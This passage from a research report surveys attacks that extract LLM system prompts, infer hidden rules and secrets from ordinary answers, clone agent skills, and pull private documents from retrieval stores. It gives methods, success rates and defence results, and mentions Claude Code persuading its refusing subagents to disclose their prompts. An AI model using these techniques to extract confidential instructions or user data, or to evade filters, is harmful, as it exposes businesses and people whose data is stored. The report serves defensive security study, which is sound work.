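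The checks against known text are better evidence. JustAsk's version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published. (This score compares embeddings, so a paraphrase can score high, and it isn't comparable to LeakAgent's scores.) Zheng and colleagues also attacked two command-line coding assistants whose prompts are public in their source code, scoring 0.87 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI. Raccoon, an existing catalogue of handwritten attacks, scored 0.92 and 0.59 respectively.

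The researchers had begun the project by simply asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its system prompt, and it immediately disclosed 6,973 tokens of instructions. The subagents to which it delegates tasks refused at first, but complied after the researchers had Claude Code persuade them.

### ExtraHerO: long prompts and hidden output

A prompt of nearly 7,000 tokens is about 70 times as long as the average one in PLeak's Poe test. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined how longer, more complex prompts affect an attack. They assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, from a persona of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000, and ran an existing handwritten attack on a GPT-4o chatbot. The attack became gradually less effective as the prompts grew longer and more structured.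 It was also less effective when software removed the model's reasoning and tool calls and showed the user only the final answer. The pilot tested only this handwritten attack, so it doesn't establish how quickly optimized queries weaken.

Their own method, ExtraHerO, is an agent-based search that recovers the prompt one part at a time. It starts from a general outline of a system prompt, with parts such as a role, a set of tools, task steps and an output format. One language model compares the target's latest reply with the outline and describes in words what is still missing. Another uses that description to write the next query. A third component stops the search when replies add nothing new and restarts it when they seem fabricated.

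On the chatbot, ExtraHerO recovered an average of 31% of the prompts' structural keywords, such as the names of tools, technical terms and rules. The best rival, a handwritten attack, recovered 20%. ExtraHerO scored 75 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, against 63 for the best rival, but two of the handwritten attacks reproduced more of the exact wording. Li and colleagues argue that overlap in wording is a misleading measure for structured prompts. They may be right for an attacker who wants to rebuild the application, but a developer worried about one particular sentence will care about the wording.

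The difference was larger on six agents that operate a phone, web browser or PC by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The researchers put their queries on web pages for the agents to read, and could observe only what the agents did or typed. Most rival attacks recovered no structural keywords, while ExtraHerO recovered 4% to 77% of the keywords, depending on the agent. The lowest figure was for SeeAct, whose prompt contains very long tool descriptions.

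Li and colleagues then added a sentence to the chatbot's system prompt telling it not to reveal the prompt. They write that all the attacks largely degraded, but this is true only of the attacks that ask for the prompt. ExtraHerO's keyword recovery fell from 50% to 15%, and that of the best handwritten attack fell from 25% to 15%. ExtraHerO thus lost its advantage on that measure, although it still scored higher in similarity of meaning, at 73 against 47. Output2prompt and PRSA, which infer the prompt from ordinary answers, improved slightly from a very low base. The instruction may not apply to them because they never ask the model to disclose anything.

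None of the attacks had been designed to overcome a defence, and Li and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapts to the instruction. They also left PLeak out of their comparison. The only chatbot they targeted was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

They also tried to measure how much a recovered prompt helps a later attack. A simple prompt injection against the chatbot worked 13% of the time without the text that ExtraHerO had recovered and 77% of the time with it. This seems to support the safety argument for secrecy, but some of the increase probably came from the injection's own wording, which also changed between the two conditions. Even adding text from the crudest extraction attack, which had recovered only about a sixth of the keywords, raised success to 54%.

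### When optimization adds to a plain request

Optimizing queries adds little for most targets, because simpler queries usually work already. Yang and colleagues extracted prompts from 89% of 1,200 applications with queries copied from public forums, and 33 of the 41 models tested in JustAsk revealed their prompts after a single request. Zheng and colleagues also compared the approaches directly, using a known prompt of 1,168 tokens and three attempts per model. Raccoon's handwritten catalogue beat JustAsk on DeepSeek V3 (0.95 to 0.75) and Gemini Flash (0.94 to 0.81), and tied with it on Claude Sonnet 4. JustAsk led only on GPT-4o, the hardest of the four models, by 0.73 to 0.70. PLeak scored below both on three of the models.

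An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4 shows how the number of attempts matters. The figures are the best similarity to the true prompt:

| Approach | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Strategies chosen at random | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Strategies chosen by JustAsk | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

With three attempts, the plain request was the best choice. Repeating it didn't improve the result, but varying the approach did. By the tenth attempt, random variation had nearly caught up with JustAsk's learned choices, so most of the gain came from trying different things, and learning mainly produced it sooner. This result comes from one model and one prompt, but it suggests that a developer with a varied list of handwritten queries can find most of what a cleverer search would.

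Searching for effective queries matters more when the model has instructions to refuse. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three invented credentials into a system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters switched off. An attacking model sent ten messages a round, kept the most successful and rewrote them for the next round. Without any protection, the model revealed the full prompt almost immediately. When the prompt included rules against revealing credentials, the attacker needed 49 rounds, or about 490 messages, to get all three. With the rules at both the beginning and end of the prompt, it needed 277 rounds.

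The attacker got nothing or a stray phrase for most of each run, then extracted all three credentials in a single round. In a shorter trial of 25 rounds, these protected versions leaked only some of the information, so a developer who had stopped there would have badly underestimated the risk.

Deep and colleagues include staff of Swept AI, which sells tools for this kind of testing, and their set-up favours the attacker. The program scored each reply by checking it for the real credentials, which a stranger wouldn't know. The retailer knows its own prompt, so it can search for leaks in its own assistant more efficiently than most attackers could. Short codes are also easier to recover than a complete prompt, but the part that matters to the retailer is a single number, the £40 limit.

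The same team attacked unprotected prompts on three models with their normal safety settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6's worst leak, a reply with all three credentials, took 300 rounds. Each model was both attacker and target, so Claude's better result may be partly because it was a less effective attacker.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a defence that looks for the links such a long search can leave between successive queries. But an attacker who knows which model the retailer rents can leave far fewer links by renting the same model and practising on invented system prompts, as LeakAgent does.

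## Inferring a prompt from ordinary answers

A customer of the bicycle retailer can learn about the £40 limit without seeing the system prompt. If the assistant offers £40 to people whose orders are a month late and never offers anyone more, customers who compare their offers can work out the rule. This is possible because the assistant follows its instructions, so its answers depend on them even when it doesn't repeat them.

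Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, measured how much answers depend on the system prompt by asking four commercial models the same questions under different prompts. On average, the choice of prompt explained 24% of the variation in the answers' embeddings. It explained 2% for general-knowledge questions, most of which have one right answer, and 43% for maths problems that the models worked through in steps.

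*Prompt inversion* uses this dependence to reconstruct a prompt from a model's answers or token probabilities, without getting the model to repeat it. Researchers use the word "recovery" for quite different results. An attacker may obtain the prompt's exact words, an equivalent prompt that produces the same behaviour, or one fact about the prompt. *PTP* (2026), which presents an inversion method, defines success as finding any member of this set:

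{ x : S(P(· | x), y) ≤ ε }

Here y is the answer the attacker observed, P(· | x) is the model's distribution of answers to a prompt x, S measures how far apart the two are, and ε is the tolerance. A prompt can count as a complete success under this definition even if it shares no sentence with the original.

The difference matters to a developer who relies on a filter that compares each answer with the system prompt and blocks copied text:

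| What the attacker recovers | At the bicycle retailer | What a copied-text filter can do |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words | The compensation rule as the developer wrote it | Block an answer that quotes the rule, but not answers from which someone reconstructs it elsewhere |
| An equivalent prompt | New instructions that lead to the same offers and refusals | Very little, unless normal answers happen to quote the prompt |
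| One fact | The limit is £40 | Block every answer containing "£40", including legitimate offers |

### From token probabilities

The richest source for inferring a prompt is the list of probabilities from which the software picks each token. Llama 2's list covers 32,000 tokens, but a user normally sees only the one picked. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, showed that the rest of the list also contains information about the prompt. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's predictions for the two versions later in the passage. The probabilities of the most likely tokens soon became almost identical, but small differences persisted among the unlikely ones.

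They then trained a second model, an inverter with 222 million parameters, on more than two million prompts, each paired with the probabilities it produced. The inverter exactly recovered 27% of unseen prompts on Llama 2 7B and 23% on the chat version, using a single list of probabilities for each prompt. These prompts were at most 64 tokens long.

The inverter sometimes recovered a prompt's structure but got the specifics wrong. For example, it reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, its publication date and the Nobel Prize as a question about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, its publication date and the Pulitzer. An attacker with such a tool might learn that the retailer's prompt has a compensation limit but get the amount wrong.

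Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from many steps of an answer instead of one. The obstacle was volume, since each step produces a full list. They got around it with a property of the model's last layer, which turns a hidden state h of D numbers into a score for every token. The score of token i is wi · h, where wi is a fixed set of weights, and a standard formula then converts the scores to probabilities. For any two tokens,

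ln pi − ln pj = (wi − wj) · h

because the conversion divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels. About D such differences therefore carry everything that h contains, and the rest of the list adds nothing. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this cuts the requirement from 100,277 probabilities per step to an estimated 4,600.

Later steps help because a model tends to echo its prompt as it writes. In one example, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" only after the model wrote "fear". With up to 64 steps, it recovered 51% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On a separate collection of programming prompts, it recovered 60%, compared with 17%.

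The results were much weaker in the cases most relevant to this report. On Llama 3 Instruct, exact recovery was 33% for prompts like those in training and 22% for programming prompts. The researchers suggest this may be because the newer model was trained more thoroughly in safety and following instructions. System prompts were harder still. Even after extra training on 50 examples from each of two collections, the inverter's guesses scored only 51 and 44 out of 100 for word overlap with the real system prompts. The inverter also transferred poorly between models. One trained on Llama 2 scored 38 on Mistral 7B, while a method that reads only text scored 61.

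Many services don't list all the probabilities, but attackers can work them out if the service has a "logit bias" setting, which lets users make chosen tokens more likely. Nazir and colleagues note that providers can block their attack by removing this setting, and that some have done so. A customer in the retailer's chat window never had access to the setting.

### From answers alone

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) needs no probabilities, but it assumes the attacker has the model's weights. That is realistic for companies such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish the weights of models they also run as services. An earlier method, output2prompt, from *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), needs only text. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov had GPT-3.5 invent system prompts from the names and descriptions of real applications in the GPT Store.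 For each of 25,000 invented prompts, they collected 64 short answers to ordinary questions about what the assistant was and what it could do. They trained an inverter to produce the prompt from these answers.

Such questions contain no sign of an extraction attempt for an input filter to detect. The table shows how the inverter performed without further training. GPT-4o judged whether the real and reconstructed prompts were likely to produce similar outputs.

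| System prompts tested | Overlap in phrasing (0–100) | Similarity of meaning (0–100) | Judged likely to behave alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, like those in training | 37 | 98 | 99% |
| Short role descriptions from a public collection | 2 | 84 | 77% |
| Real GPT Store prompts | 6 | 90 | 66% |

For the real prompts, the inverter's guesses had roughly the right meaning but almost none of the wording. The evidence about meaning is weaker than it looks, because the test included only 29 real prompts and GPT-4o compared the text of each guess with the true prompt, not the answers the two led to. The embedding similarity scores are also high for almost any guess. In Morris and colleagues' tests, guesses that shared hardly any phrasing with the true prompt still scored about 75, and Nazir and colleagues stopped reporting the measure for this reason.

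The inverter was trained only on GPT-3.5's answers but worked on other models. It scored at least 97 for meaning on GPT-4, Llama 3 and two others, though overlap in phrasing fell as low as 13. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that needs no training and uses five answers instead of 64.

Morris and colleagues concluded that a provider could protect its prompts completely by returning only text and always picking the most likely token. That now looks too optimistic. These measures stop an attacker from learning more by repeating one question, but the answers to different questions may each reflect a different part of the prompt.

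Inversion from answers cannot recover parts of a prompt that the answers don't reflect. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a prompt that makes the assistant a historian until the user types a certain keyword, and a technology forecaster afterwards. Without the keyword, the inverter would find only the historian. It would also miss the retailer's rule against advice on brake repairs until someone asked about brakes. The inverter also wrote only about 200 tokens regardless of the original's length, condensing prompts of 433 tokens to less than half. This may be why output2prompt did so badly in Li and colleagues' comparison, which included much longer prompts.

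### Copying the rules instead of the text

A competitor who wants the retailer's compensation policy does not need the developer's exact wording. In *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction*, Hua, Xu and Li (2026) directly copied the behaviour of agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and data that an agent loads when a task needs them. Their attack, SkillClone, submits valid tasks and writes a program that imitates the answers. It then looks for tasks on which the program and the agent give different answers and uses them to correct the program.

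The researchers tested SkillClone on 30 skills whose rules have checkable answers. When the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, SkillClone beat a trivial guess on 19 of 21 skills taken from public sources and averaged 82% accuracy across all 21. One skill calculated total pay as 1.3 times base salary plus the value of shares. The attacking model, given only the public description, guessed salary plus shares and was wrong every time. After querying the skill, it included the 1.3 multiplier and got every answer right. The researchers also changed hidden rules in 11 skills so that the attacker could not know them from public sources, and querying still beat guessing on 10 of them.

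With DeepSeek V4 Pro running the agent, average accuracy rose from 25% with no queries to 64% after 42, but only to 78% after 82. Long lists were harder to recover than single rules. For one skill, 24 queries covered only three of the codebook's 230 entries, and that clone failed completely.

The £40 limit is an easy secret to infer. If the assistant will say whether it can approve a given sum, a customer can halve the range each time and find any whole-pound limit up to £100 in seven questions.

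Hua and colleagues also ran the attack against two filters, one to block extraction attempts and one to block answers that copied the skill's text. The filters had caught all four direct requests in an earlier check. Against SkillClone, they refused 4 of 5,508 queries and withheld 398 answers, 319 of them from a single skill whose normal answers quote its own text. The attack failed on that skill, but its accuracy stayed the same or rose on 18 of the 21 skills. The successful clones shared only 35% to 59% of their tokens with the originals.

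All of these skills were public and followed fixed rules. A prompt valued for its tone or judgement would be harder to copy this way and harder to score.

### Testing whether a known prompt is in use

The owner of a prompt can use the same dependence to detect copying. Suppose a rival launches an assistant that behaves suspiciously like the retailer's. The retailer already has the prompt's text and needs only to test whether the rival is using it. In *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*, Levin and colleagues (2025) call this test *prompt membership inference*.

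In Chen and colleagues' version, the owner asks both assistants the same ordinary questions and compares the embeddings of their answers. Two assistants will often agree simply because a question has one sensible answer, so the owner also collects answers under an unrelated prompt from the same field. The evidence is the difference:

gap = similarity(owner's answers, suspect's answers) − similarity(owner's answers, unrelated prompt's answers)

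In one test on Claude, a paraphrased copy scored 0.937, which was 0.091 higher than the unrelated prompt. Because this margin is small, the owner needs to ask many questions, and the researchers recommend at least 25.

Across 288,000 answers, the gap from a copied prompt was larger than the gap from an unrelated prompt 88% of the time when both assistants ran on the same model and 73% of the time when they ran on different models, where chance would be 50%. In tests on Claude, completely rewriting the stolen prompt did little to hide it. But adding one sentence about style reduced the test to near chance on one task with short answers. Chen and colleagues advise against relying on the method when the suspect knows about it.

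They calculate that a majority vote over 25 questions would catch a copy more than 99.9% of the time, assuming the questions are independent. That figure applies only to real copies. An unrelated prompt has an average gap of about zero, so it could get a bare majority by chance, and an owner should set a stricter threshold before accusing anyone. A company in OpenEvidence's position could use a strong result to support a demand to see the rival's prompt, but the result would not prove how the rival got the text.

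### A secret word in an unrelated story

Inversion and cloning work on instructions that are supposed to affect the answers, but two studies from 2026 looked at information that should have had no effect on them.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave a model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. They then showed a second copy of the model two stories with different secrets and asked which one was written with a given word as its secret. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another condition, they told the first model to avoid every theme and image connected with the word.

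| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

The secret word appeared in none of the stories, so a filter for it would have blocked none of them. The stories revealed the word through setting and imagery. One written with "violin" as the secret featured an old stringed instrument and a bow. For Opus, the reader named the exact word within 20 guesses in 14 of 30 trials.

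Even the low figures in the last column mean that the secret leaks, because a reader who is wrong 91% of the time about GPT-5.4's stories would be right 91% of the time by choosing the other option. When Opus was told to avoid "patience", it wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding. Sonnet, also told to avoid the secret, set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but when the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room.

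Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the hidden word was. Opus told the same one for 11 of the 15 words. Five-paragraph essays clearly leaked the word only when Llama 4 wrote them. Among older Llama models, those with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the one with 70 billion reached 84%. Leakage therefore seems to require a capable model that has room to choose what to write about. A reply about a late parcel leaves little room, and real hidden context is much longer than one word, so the courier memo would probably be harder to detect in the reply than "violin" was.

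### A number the model avoids

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number of one to eight digits and told them never to reveal it. The models refused every direct request. The researchers then made harmless requests, many of them for lists of random numbers, and trained a separate decoder for each model to infer the secret from the answers. They used 1,000 secrets of each length and held out a tenth for testing.

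The decoders recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini; a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. The four-digit result is more impressive because almost none of the four-digit test numbers had appeared in training, while all the two-digit ones had. The decoders got 41% of individual digits right for eight-digit secrets on Gemini, compared with 10% by chance.

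On Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the decoder performed at chance for secrets of four or more digits. It identified single-digit secrets 99% of the time on Grok and 37% of the time on GPT-5.4 nano.

The likely cause is that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, even where it would turn up by accident. The researchers define this suppression as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

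where P(secret) is how often the protected number appears among the numbers of that length the model writes, and P(uniform) is how often it would appear if every number were equally likely. For a two-digit secret, P(uniform) is 1%. If the model writes the secret only 0.2% of the time, suppression is 0.8, and the missing number stands out in a long enough list.

Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the difference between models that leak and models that don't. Among the models that leak, the relationship is unclear, and Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 while suppressing slightly less. The effect of wording is better evidence of a link between suppression and leakage. On Opus, a long and emphatic confidentiality policy raised the decoder's accuracy to 64% per digit, while a terse request to keep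 the number private left it at 5%, no better than chance. Gemini suppressed the number almost completely under any wording.

For the retailer, emphatic instructions to protect the £40 limit could therefore make the number easier to find. But the attacker must know which model the assistant uses and how many digits the secret has, and the reported figures come from the most revealing requests. A bicycle shop's assistant also has no reason to list random numbers, and stories, recipes and quizzes full of numbers leaked nothing detectable from any model.

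Fairoze and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary use. They gave Opus random selections from 15 memories about one person, such as a health condition or a financial event, and had it do routine writing tasks. A trained classifier was then used to predict from the text whether a particular memory had been in the context. It detected 64% of the memories that were present and wrongly reported about 32% of those that were absent. If a memory is equally likely to be present or absent, about two-thirds of positive results are correct, which is too few to establish anything about a particular customer.

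A language model that looked for explicit mentions of the memories found only 8%, with false alarms in 2.4% of cases. At the same false-alarm rate, the classifier found 14%. Developers who check for leaks by reading the answers, or by having a model read them, can therefore miss leaks that a classifier would find.

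## Extracting retrieved documents and agent memory

Fairoze and colleagues put the memories into the context themselves before looking for traces of them. In a working assistant, search software selects which documents and memories the model receives for each question. The bicycle retailer's system prompt is part of every request, but the courier memo is included only when the software selects it as relevant. If a customer's message retrieves only pages about brake pads, no wording can extract the memo, because the model never received it.

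An attacker has to get the search software to fetch a private document and then get the model to disclose it. An honest user can do both by accident. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks a medical assistant about the common side effects of radiation therapy and gets an answer that includes details of an identifiable patient.

### Fetching and disclosing

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measured the two steps separately. They ran six published attacks, each limited to 200 questions. Coverage is the number of different passages the search software fetched, as a share of the most that 200 questions could have fetched. The disclosure rate is the share of questions for which the answer reproduced more than half the wording of at least one fetched passage. The researchers found that

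leakage ≈ coverage × disclosure rate

The table shows one simple attack on a store of emails from the energy company Enron. The questions were the same for every model.

| Model | Coverage | Disclosure rate | Product | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.0% | 84.5% | 73.5% | 69.5% |
| o4-mini | 83.3% | 31.7% | 26.4% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.5% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
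| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Coverage hardly varied, so the differences in leakage came from the models. Another attack, RAG-Thief, extracted 64.4% from DeepSeek-V3 on the same emails and only 3.3% from GPT-5.1, although DeepSeek-V3 looks like the safe choice here. A developer who compares models using a single attack could easily pick the wrong model.

The tested models that followed instructions better also tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58), much as they do with system prompts. Some useful product features also help the attacker. For example, when Zhang and colleagues added a component that rewrites each question into several searches, even badly chosen questions reached more of the store.

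### Reaching new documents without looking strange

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, a paper for the KDD data-mining conference, describe the attacker's aim as an optimization problem. The attacker chooses a series of questions so that the answers, taken together, contain as much as possible of the documents they want and as little as possible of everything else:

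score = coverage of wanted documents − λ × coverage of other documents

An attacker who minds irrelevant text more would choose a larger weight λ. A competitor who wants only the retailer's supplier contracts would set it high. If the attacker wants the whole document store, every document is a target and the second term disappears.

The score counts all the answers together, so a question that fetches the same five documents as the last one adds nothing, and the attacker wants each question to fetch new ones. But questions chosen only for novelty soon stop resembling either the stored documents or anything a customer would ask. On the benchmark's medical records, the two attacks that worked directly on embeddings mostly fetched documents with a similarity of about 0.2 to the question, where 1 is a perfect match. For the two that wrote natural questions about the documents' subject, the similarity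 was around 0.4. Search software normally returns the closest matches even when they are poor, so strange questions still fetch something unless the developer sets a minimum similarity.

### Six attacks on four collections

Qi and colleagues built stores from four collections: patients' exchanges with doctors (HealthCareMagic), the Enron emails, text about Harry Potter, and an encyclopedia of Pokémon. They searched the stores with three embedding models of different sizes and generated answers with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. These last four models date from 2024, so the comparisons between attacks are more useful today than the absolute rates.

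The table shows what percentage of the documents each attack fetched were new, averaged over the four collections. If 200 questions fetch five documents each, a score of 60.9% means 609 different documents out of 1,000 fetched.

| Attack | How it chooses the next question | No defence | With a minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Has a language model write an unrelated sentence | 11.7% | 6.0% |
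| Random tokens | Strings random tokens together | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random embedding | Searches for text that matches a randomly chosen embedding | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Searches for text far from the documents already found | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak (also called RAG-Thief) | Alternates between new topics and continuations of found text | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | Asks natural questions on related topics | 24.5% | 31.3% |

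Requiring a minimum similarity reduces the total number of documents fetched, so the share that are new can rise even if the number of new documents falls. IKEA's higher score in the last column therefore doesn't mean that the defence helped it reach more documents.

DGEA reached the most new documents, but it did well only when the attacker optimized the questions on the target's embedding model. Its coverage fell sharply with any other model, which is the same transfer problem PLeak had. CopyBreak and IKEA generate questions in natural language, and their results barely depended on the embedding model.

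In the disclosure step, all the attacks except IKEA used the same explicit instruction to reproduce the fetched text, and they recovered a lot of it. IKEA gave no such instruction and mostly received paraphrases, so it recovered much less.

How a company stores its documents also affects how much private information attackers get per word fetched. They got the least when documents were split into fixed-length passages and the most when documents were reduced to short statements of fact, such as which patient takes which drug, because those statements leave out everything else.

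### What the four defences stopped

The first defence sets a minimum similarity below which the software fetches nothing. Qi and colleagues call it the strongest of the four. A threshold of 0.3 clearly reduced the coverage of the two embedding attacks and the two random ones, but had less effect on CopyBreak and IKEA. A threshold of 0.5 or above stopped nearly all extraction, but it also withheld many documents that ordinary users needed.

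The second defence is an instruction in the system prompt to withhold private information found in the retrieved documents. It reduced disclosure for most attacks but did little against IKEA, whose questions rarely produce answers that look sensitive.

The third defence, summarizing, tells the model to give only as much of the documents as the question requires. It reduced copying in every attack, though by very different amounts. On medical collections added in two other languages, it cut the random-token attack's score for copied wording from 100 to 4 in Vietnamese but only from 61 to 36 in Chinese.

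Summarizing retrieved documents can make answers much worse. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, had a separate model summarize the documents before the assistant read them. Word-for-word extraction fell to zero, but a judging model chose the resulting answers over the normal ones only 20% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. Zhang and colleagues also found that a summarizer made answers less faithful to the documents.

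The fourth defence has a language model read each question and reject any that seem intended to extract documents. It blocked most of the attacks, but again not IKEA. Such filters can also reject questions from genuine users. When He et al. tested DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, it flagged 96% of a public collection of complex but harmless prompts.

Qi and colleagues also tried rewriting all the stored documents in advance, so that the model had no original wording to copy. This protected the text better than summarizing it or instructing the model to withhold it. They estimate this would cost about $6,100 for the 517,000 Enron emails and $34 for the 26,000 Harry Potter entries. At those rates, rewriting 10,000 documents would cost roughly $13 to $120, which the retailer could easily afford. But rewriting keeps the meaning, so the rewritten courier memo would still reveal which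 courier the retailer is about to drop.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Attackers usually try to get around a defence, so testing it only against fixed attacks can't show how well it will hold up. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks adapted to a defence, using DeepSeek-V3 and a store of financial texts. A filter on incoming questions cut leakage from all six existing attacks to 2% or less. When the researchers rewrote the attacks' instructions to get past the filter, leakage rose to as much as 60%. A second filter, which blocked answers that copied the documents, cut the maximum to 30%.

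SECRET, an attack by He and colleagues, adapts both its extraction instruction and its questions. One language model rewrites the instruction and another scores the target's response, until the target discloses documents. The questions alternate between looking for new topics and exploring around documents already found. The researchers tested SECRET on stores of 1,000 documents, with ten fetched per question, so reaching every document would take at least 100 questions.

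The next table gives the results for the medical store when the system prompt included an instruction not to disclose documents. The older attacks are five existing or adapted methods.

| Model | Best older attack, 300 questions | SECRET, 100 questions | SECRET, 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 18.9% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.4% | 29.7% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 28.8% | 45.7% |
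| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.8% | 29.7% | 49.4% |

An instruction that stopped every older attack on two of the models therefore gave little protection against an attack that could adapt to it. Four differently worded instructions made almost no difference to SECRET's results on Gemini. Mixing public documents into the store helped modestly. SECRET eventually extracted 44% of the private documents when there were a fifth as many public documents as private ones, and 34% when there were equal numbers. These models are now old, and 1,000 documents is a small store, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants. *ALDEN* (2026) reports better results than earlier attacks, but the researchers tested it only on a standard system without filters.

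Such leaks also happen outside the laboratory. He et al. cite an earlier survey, GPTs-Filtor, which found that 618 of 1,331 customized versions of ChatGPT leaked files. The 3,645 exposed files included internal audit records from a bank.

### Questions that any customer might ask

*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces IKEA, the attack that filters repeatedly failed to detect. In its basic form, the attacker knows only the general subject of the document store, such as healthcare. The program asks about related topics, and no single question gives a filter reasonable grounds to block it. It avoids topics that produce no useful answer and moves on when answers begin to repeat.

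The researchers sent 256 questions to an assistant running Llama 3.1 8B. When several filters screened incoming questions, three older attacks extracted nothing from any of the five stores. On the medical store, the newer attack, IKEA, scored 0.87 without defences, 0.88 with the input filters and 0.85 with a filter on copied text.

These scores compare the number of different documents extracted with the most that the questions could have fetched, not with the size of the whole store. The model received four passages per question, so 256 questions could expose at most 1,024 of the store's 112,000 records, which is less than 1%. The attacker also did not get the original wording, as the overlap with the real text was only 0.28. On Zhang and colleagues' stricter test, which counts copied wording, IKEA's leakage ranged from 1% to 31% of the possible maximum.

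A competitor may not need the documents' exact wording to copy an assistant. Wang and colleagues used the answers to 512 questions to build a copy of an assistant with 1,000 Pokémon entries. The copy answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while copies built with two older attacks got none right. The original scored 92% in a different test, so the copy was useful but far from complete.

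An attacker also has to separate the store's contents from what the model learned in training. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing the assistant's answer with an ordinary model's, and reports extraction rates above 91% for stores that cover a single field.

IKEA is difficult to detect from a series of questions. Wang and colleagues tested two detectors that caught nearly all cases of the older attacks. With false alarms limited to 1%, the better one caught 3% of IKEA cases. Allowing 10% false alarms raised this to 24%, but few companies would accept flagging one genuine customer in ten. The researchers also tried replacing a tenth of the fetched documents with irrelevant ones. IKEA's score on the Pokémon store fell from 0.61 to 0.13, but the assistant's accuracy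 fell from 94% to zero.

### How many questions would expose 10,000 documents?

Suppose the bicycle retailer's store grows to 10,000 documents and the software fetches five for each question. The smallest number of questions that could expose all of it is

10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000

This minimum assumes that every question fetches five documents that no earlier question fetched. In practice the results overlap. If each question fetched five documents at random, the share of the store that 2,000 questions would reach is

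1 − (1 − 5/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 63%

Seeing every document would take about 19,600 questions on average, because nearly all the later ones would return documents the attacker already had.

Real searches overlap even more, probably because some documents match many questions and others are rarely the closest match. With no defence, SECRET extracted about 29% of the medical store with the minimum number of questions and about 49% with three times as many, on every model except Claude, where it extracted less. Random fetching would have reached 63% and 95%. If SECRET's percentages held for the retailer's larger store, 2,000 questions would expose about 2,900 documents and 6,000 questions about 4,900.

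The retailer could fetch fewer documents per question, which raises the minimum number of questions. He et al. varied this from 5 to 20 documents per question and found that SECRET still extracted about 30% at the minimum. Fetching five documents instead of ten therefore doubles the number of questions an attacker must ask to extract the same share, but it also gives the model less information for answering genuine customers.

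If the retailer limits each account to 50 questions a day, one account can see at most 250 documents a day and needs at least 40 days to see the whole store. But 20 accounts could do it in two days, so the retailer would also have to make new accounts hard to open or watch for many accounts working through the store together.

Even a strict limit doesn't protect the courier memo, because a competitor who suspects that the retailer is about to change couriers may need only one question to fetch it. Limits are useful against someone copying the store in bulk. To protect a single damaging document, the retailer has to keep it out of the index or have the software check the customer's permissions before it searches.

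### Extracting an agent's memory

Many agents store records of earlier tasks and fetch the most similar ones when a new task arrives. Document retrieval uses the same kind of search, but an agent's records contain what users typed, which can be more sensitive than a company's documents. For example, a doctor's request for treatment advice can include a patient's condition.

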